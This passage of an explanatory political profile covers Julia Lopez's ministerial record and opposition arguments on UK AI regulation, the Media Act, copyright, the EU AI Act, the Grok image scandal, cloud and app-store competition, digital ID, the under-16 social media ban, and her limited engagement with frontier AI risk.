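- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, where it matters, how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness:** AI should not discriminate unlawfully or undermine people's rights.
- **Accountability and governance:** somebody identifiable should be responsible for a system.
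- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a harmful result.

A team inside government would watch for new risks and gaps between regulators. Ministers expected eventually to require regulators to take the principles into account, but only if the voluntary version proved too weak. In *Publication of AI Regulation White Paper*, a letter to MPs that Lopez put on her website, Donelan (2023) contrasted this with "rigid approaches taken elsewhere". The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which sets legal duties according to risk.

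Critics thought it was too weak from the start. PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks* reported that technology companies were among those asking for legislation by the time the government responded to its consultation in February 2024. The Conservatives left office without creating even the duty on regulators.

Lopez was not the AI minister. The government's page for her post, *Minister of State (Minister for Data and Digital Infrastructure)*, lists telecoms, broadband, data strategy, the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but does not mention AI. Donelan, as secretary of state, presented the white paper and signed its foreword. Viscount Camrose, who joined DSIT on the same day as Lopez, was Minister for AI and Intellectual Property and handled the AI programme in the Lords, according to *The Viscount Camrose*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of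 privacy professionals. In the Commons, that work fell to the technology minister, first Paul Scully and then Saqib Bhatti, according to the government's page *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*.

At the old DCMS, the Office for AI, which worked on the policy, also reported to the Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy. Lopez was not in government when ministers first set out the approach, in a paper that Hansard's *AI* (2022) dates to 18 July 2022. She was on leave in November 2023, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety and launched the AI Safety Institute.

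She did defend the policy, and she mentioned the white paper, which changed no law, in her data speech. Her closest involvement with AI as a minister was clause 11 of that bill. A version of that clause now governs when a company can let software make an important decision about someone.

### The Media Act, and AI and copyright

Lopez was also responsible for media policy, and her other department published a draft Media Bill on the same day as the AI white paper. She was on leave when the full bill reached the Commons that November, but was back for its final stages there in January 2024. The bill required smart televisions to make the apps of the BBC, ITV and other public service broadcasters easy to find, and smart speakers to play UK radio stations on request. It made the largest streaming services follow a content code from Ofcom. It also let Channel 4 make its own programmes, which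 ministers had chosen instead of selling the channel.

The Media Act's most disputed clause repealed an unused 2013 provision that could have made news publishers outside an officially recognised regulator pay both sides' legal costs, even in cases they won. Publishers had called the provision a threat to press freedom, while campaigners for victims of press intrusion saw it as the only real incentive to join such a regulator. The Act became law on 24 May 2024, the same day the data bill ran out of time.

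The dispute over AI and copyright involved both of her departments. Developers train AI models on huge quantities of text, images and music, and many writers, artists and record companies want them to ask permission and pay. In 2022 the government proposed letting anyone with lawful access to works copy them for this kind of analysis, including for profit. It dropped the idea early in 2023 after protests from the creative industries, and asked both sides to agree a voluntary code instead. In February 2024 it admitted that they could not agree one, and said ministers from DSIT and DCMS would take over the talks.

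Lopez was a minister in both and was responsible for the creative industries, so she had an obvious interest in the outcome. But intellectual property was formally Camrose's subject, as the Intellectual Property Office (2023) noted when it welcomed his appointment. The talks had produced neither a code nor a bill by the election. Labour's Feryal Clark then took over responsibility for copyright from Camrose, according to The Bookseller's *Publishers' Licensing Services welcomes appointment of Feryal Clark MP as new minister*.

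## What has she argued about AI and technology in opposition?

For most of her time as shadow technology secretary, Lopez faced Liz Kendall, who took charge of DSIT in September 2025 in Keir Starmer's Labour government. They met most often at question time, where Lopez usually got two short questions. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) collects many of these exchanges, a lot of which are taken up with jokes. In the first, on 10 September, Lopez asked how much an efficiency plan introduced by Kendall's predecessor had cut the civil service, and complained that AI was "screaming for cheap electricity". Kendall replied that technology would free public servants from red tape, and that the Conservatives had created much of it.

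Lopez's longer speeches show her views more clearly. She made them in reply to government statements or in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. In both settings she was speaking for the Conservatives, and she only occasionally said that an opinion was her own.

### Brexit and the EU AI Act

On 20 May 2026 Lopez asked Kendall to guarantee that Labour's "reset" of relations with the EU would not bring Britain into line with any EU technology rules, including the AI Act. Kendall did not give the guarantee. She said the government wanted to be closer to Europe but would keep its "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach to regulation.

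Lopez tried again, saying ministers had been telling people privately that Britain must not lose its freedom to set its own rules on AI, data and agricultural technology. She wanted Kendall to admit publicly that Brexit had given Britain "a competitive advantage in the industries of the future". According to Parallel Parliament, Kendall answered that she never got involved in briefings. She added that Britain had attracted more venture capital for tech and AI in the past year than France and Germany combined.

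Lopez gave no example of a company that had gained from the freedom she was defending. Kendall's investment figure gives her case little support, because in March Lopez had credited the growth of British tech to Conservative measures such as tax relief for people who invest in start-ups and the Tech City programme in east London, both of which began years before the 2016 referendum. The freedom is also less useful to British firms that sell AI systems in the EU, because they have to follow the AI Act whatever Parliament decides.

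She also did not say what rules Britain should have instead. Someone can oppose copying the EU's law and still want a British one, or prefer the Conservatives' 2023 approach of relying on existing regulators.

### Grok and the threat to block X

In early January 2026 there was public outrage after people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to undress women and children in photographs. When Kendall made a statement to the Commons on 12 January, Lopez agreed with much of it. She called the practice wrong and in many cases illegal, and backed enforcement by Ofcom and the government's ban on "nudification" tools. She also expected AI companies, "regardless of the law", to prevent misuse before they release a product, through "rigorous red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. She did not ask for a law requiring this.

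She objected to blocking X altogether, which she said ministers had floated over the weekend. The site had 21 million monthly users in Britain, and no government had proposed blocking TikTok, Google or Facebook because criminals misused them. She said people also used X to uncover scandals and start democratic revolutions, which was why Iran's rulers wanted to block the internet during protests. She asked Kendall whether the government had taken advice on American retaliation, since people close to President Trump had threatened sanctions.

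Kendall replied that the power to block a site was already in the Online Safety Act, which the Conservatives had passed in 2023. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block access to a platform if it believes the company is refusing to obey the law. Kendall said Lopez should say so if she disagreed with her own government's legislation.

This was a good answer, because Lopez had called blocking extraordinary without mentioning that her party had legislated for it. But a government can have a power and still be wrong to use it in a particular case, and Lopez's stated test was that enforcement should be credible and proportionate. The Act reserves blocking for companies that refuse to comply, so the two sides were closer than they sounded.

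They also disagreed about whether the images broke the law. Lopez said that some of them were in "a legal grey area", because an image can be degrading without being criminal, and she worried that arguing over these would distract regulators from the worst crimes. Eight days later Kendall told MPs that Lopez had called "the issues" a legal grey area, dropping the word "some". In her own reply on 12 January, Kendall had said that sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime and that creating them was "going to be" one, so there was still a gap in the law, which the government was closing.

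### Dependence on American technology

Lopez made her two most substantial speeches on technology in Westminster Hall on 10 and 11 March 2026, both of which Parallel Parliament prints. The first was on technological sovereignty. She said this did not mean building everything in Britain, which would be unrealistic. It meant understanding which foreign companies and countries the economy relied on, and not giving away so much power that Britain lost its influence over them. She traced her interest to three supply crises during her time in government: covid, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Brexit. (She had voted for Brexit.)

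Cloud computing was her main example. Businesses and public bodies rent storage and computing power in other companies' data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft dominate the British market. Lopez thought the government had learned the danger of relying on Chinese equipment but had then accepted very heavy dependence on American firms. She did not consider the two risks equivalent, but said that "sensible allies hedge their risks". Iran had attacked three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf within a week, so relying on a few sites was also physically risky. She wanted more small data centres alongside those of the largest companies, and a more strategic use of public contracts. She also wanted Britain to make itself indispensable to some supply chain, as Taiwan and the Netherlands have done in computer chips.

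The next day she turned to app stores. Apple and Google charge developers up to 30% on digital purchases, and she said these fees bring each company up to £2 billion in net revenue in the UK. A 2024 Act, passed by the Conservatives, lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) order the largest platforms to change how they behave. In February the CMA had instead accepted voluntary commitments from both companies. Developers and competition lawyers had told Lopez they were worried that the regulator had "gone soft" and that this reflected political direction. She added that the CMA had told her the voluntary route could bring faster results.

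Near the end of that speech, Lopez turned to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. She said they might increase competition by helping people shop around, but her "real worry" about AI was that an agent choosing what to show a customer could leave out small sellers, or that AI companies could charge them for a place in its selection. This would repeat the app store problem with a new set of gatekeepers. She asked the government and the regulator to start thinking about it, but didn't propose a rule.

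Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Lopez* reproduces the government's replies to her written questions that week. On cloud services, the government pointed out that in July 2025 the CMA had found practices that made it harder to switch provider and limited competition. The CMA had recommended that its board consider prioritising a further investigation. Ministers said the decision was the board's alone and that they had not discussed it with the regulator. Lopez also asked about the risk of concentrating the government's AI partnerships among a few large American companies. The government called the agreements a framework for voluntary collaboration and said it was also backing British firms through a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund.

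These answers support Lopez's argument about the cloud market, where the regulator had found much the same problem. They are weaker evidence for the charge of political interference. Still, the government had openly asked the CMA to support the "overriding national priority" of economic growth, so it had little need to press the regulator privately as well.

The March speeches also make her position on EU rules look less like a general dislike of regulation. The 2024 Act that she wanted the CMA to use more firmly covers much of the same ground as the EU's Digital Markets Act. She seems to care more about who writes the rules, as she did in her maiden speech. Her call for firmer use of the Act is in some tension with her earlier argument about X, in which she cited American retaliation as a reason for caution. One way to reconcile the two is that Britain is more vulnerable to such threats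 the more it depends on American companies, but she did not make that connection herself.

Much of what she wanted for British tech was standard Conservative economics: low taxes, cheap energy and more capital for growing companies. She accused Labour of chasing headlines about foreign investment instead. In December 2025 she told Kendall that Trump had put the US-UK technology deal "on ice". Kendall replied that the partnership had delivered more than £30 billion of investment. In an April 2026 post on her website, *Julia Hammers Government for Loss of AI Investment*, Lopez accused the government of losing important AI projects.

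She followed up with more written questions, including one about the government's AI computing clusters. Ministers replied that Isambard-AI in Bristol had about 5,448 Nvidia chips when it launched in July 2025 and the same number in April 2026. On 21 May she asked when the government had bought the chips, presumably to show that the Conservatives had ordered them. She also asked that day whether higher employment costs were leading businesses to replace workers with AI. The question implies that Labour's tax and employment policies are partly responsible for job losses from AI.

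### Mandatory digital ID

In autumn 2025 Starmer announced a digital identity that people would need to prove their right to work. Lopez, whose brief at DCMS had included digital identity, told Kendall on 13 October that the Conservatives opposed a mandatory scheme "in principle and in practice".

Lopez argued that a government should have to earn citizens' trust and that compulsory ID reversed this principle. The government had said that nobody would have to obtain an ID but that people would need one for some purposes. Lopez replied that people can't meaningfully consent to something they need in order to work. She also expected ministers to extend the scheme into other parts of life.

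Her practical objections were about migration and security. She argued that gangs that employ people illegally already avoid the authorities, so they would ignore a new check. A central database would attract hackers, she said, and testers had broken into the government's existing sign-on system that March. She added that online checks for renting, employment and criminal records already existed. Private companies verified identities, and people who preferred paper could use it.

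Kendall said digital checks would quickly show which employers were carrying them out, giving officials better intelligence about rogue firms. She said Britain could learn from other countries' mistakes on security. She also noted that Chris Philp, the shadow home secretary, had spoken in February of "very significant benefits" from digital ID and had said in August that the party should consider it. She added that Badenoch had said in June that she had changed her position and would look at the idea if it could solve difficult problems.

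If Kendall quoted Philp and Badenoch correctly, the party had been more open to the idea than Lopez's speech implied. The change of direction was awkward for Philp. Badenoch's remark was conditional, so she could have considered the idea and rejected it. None of this shows that Lopez herself had ever supported a mandatory scheme.

On 12 November Lopez asked how much the scheme would reduce illegal migration by the end of the Parliament. Kendall said it would help but gave no figure, even after Lopez pointed out that Kendall had not offered even a range. Reducing illegal migration was the government's main public argument for making the ID compulsory, so the lack of an estimate was a serious weakness.

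### Keeping under-16s off social media

Lopez wanted the state to do more where children were concerned. On 20 January 2026 Kendall announced a consultation on children's use of phones and social media. Badenoch had already called for a ban for under-16s, and Lopez accused Starmer of putting off a difficult issue. She said Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, was the only senior Labour figure she knew to be clearly in favour of a ban. She described the Conservative approach as "policing age, not policing speech", meaning that children would be kept off the platforms while adults kept their freedom online.

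Lopez gave her fullest case on 24 February, in a debate on a Liberal Democrat motion that she opposed as a "blank cheque". She argued that the danger lay in how social media works as well as in what children see there. Platforms design their algorithms to hold attention, and so reward outrage and comparison while children's self-control is still developing. She admitted to having some reservations about a ban herself, and went through the main objections:

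- **Teenagers will get round it.** She accepted this, but said that age limits on alcohol are imperfect too and still change what people think is normal. A ban could work by removing "a critical mass" of children.
- **It will bring in compulsory digital ID.** Other countries had stopped platforms from insisting on official ID, she said, and had made them offer several ways to check a user's age.
- **Isolated children will lose support.** She would leave messaging, health and educational services open to them.

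Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party asked why the Conservatives had not included a ban in the Online Safety Act. Lopez answered that the bill already covered too many causes, and that the debate had since moved from illegal content to addictive design. Blackman also said that Conservative ministers had refused her requests to ban forums encouraging suicide and eating disorders. Lopez said she was not claiming "a moral high ground". She now preferred an age limit, partly because workable laws against particular activities were difficult to write.

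That is a reasonable explanation for changing her mind. But Labour's Natasha Irons raised a harder problem when she asked why, if the design of platforms was causing the harm, the Conservatives had watered down measures to make them safer by design. Lopez said she had already explained the choices behind the Act and did not want to go over them again.

Labour MPs repeatedly voted down the Conservative-backed amendment. Alliance News' *UK MPs reject social media ban for under-16s for third time* (2026) reports that the Commons rejected it for the third time on 22 April, by 260 votes to 161. The education minister Olivia Bailey said the consultation should come first. On 15 June, three days before a by-election in Makerfield, the government announced a ban that would take effect in early 2027.

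The Conservative Party's website statement *Labour Forced into U-Turn on Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) said the U-turn would not have happened without the Conservatives working alongside parents and campaigners. Lopez also claimed a victory over Starmer, but she thanked Labour backbenchers and, above all, bereaved parents, as well as Badenoch and Lord Nash, the Conservative peer behind the amendment. The party had forced the votes, but nine in ten parents who answered the consultation also wanted a ban, so it is hard to tell how much difference the Conservatives made.

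Lopez spent most of her response that day asking how the ban would work, according to Westminster Brief's *Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026). She asked who would pay for Ofcom's extra duties and what would happen to pictures of children's faces taken for age checks. She also asked how the government's plan to keep under-18s away from romantic or sexual chatbots would apply to 16-year-olds, who have reached the age of consent. Kendall said that the law already strictly limited the use of data from age checks, that Ofcom would review its own resources first, and that the chatbot rule followed the one for pornography.

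Lopez had also asked Kendall to rule out requiring digital ID to use social media, and to rule out software that scans images on adults' own phones. Kendall did not directly address either request in her reply.

Lopez also asked about free speech. After violence in Belfast, Kendall had promised faster removal of illegal posts in "times of crisis". Lopez asked how the government would define a crisis, and warned that a badly designed power could hide legitimate political comment and worsen the unrest it was meant to calm. Kendall said the new code dealt with illegal material, such as incitement to violence.

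### Frontier AI and loss of control

Lopez does not appear to have taken a public position on slowing AI development, on a British AI bill, or on catastrophic risk from AI, including the possibility that people could lose control of very advanced systems. Westminster Brief's list of her Commons contributions between June 2025 and 1 July 2026 includes no session on AI safety. The list ends before the party conference in October, so she may have said something since.

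Parallel Parliament (2025) lists no contribution from Lopez to the Westminster Hall debate on AI safety that the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened on 10 December 2025. She spoke in the same chamber on digital ID two days earlier and on the Online Safety Act five days later. This is weak evidence of her priorities, since front-bench teams share out such debates. On 20 May 2026 another MP asked ministers about warnings that advanced AI could be as dangerous as nuclear or biological threats, according to Westminster Brief. Lopez's two questions in that session were about the EU and Brexit.

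Lopez came closest to addressing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in her remark about red teaming during the Grok affair. Testing before release is also a common proposal for more dangerous systems, but she was talking about intimate images and child abuse, so the remark is weak evidence of a policy on frontier AI.

Her party had not said much more. In January 2025 Alan Mak, her predecessor as shadow technology secretary, took credit for the world's first AI safety summit, which Sunak had hosted, but his complaint about Labour was that it was squandering Britain's lead in AI. When the Conservatives announced their new shadow cabinet in September 2026, they described the priorities of most of its members, from North Sea oil to welfare cuts and student loans, but did not mention AI in any of these descriptions.

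Labour was not promising a dedicated AI law either, at least until Starmer left office, so there was little visible difference between the parties on that question. When asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister in the Lords pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Burnham's government has since talked more about the risks, though its ministers have not all taken the same view. In October its AI minister said there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). By early December Burnham was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines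 Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported. It is unclear from Lopez's known arguments about Brexit, competition and energy prices whether she agrees with him.
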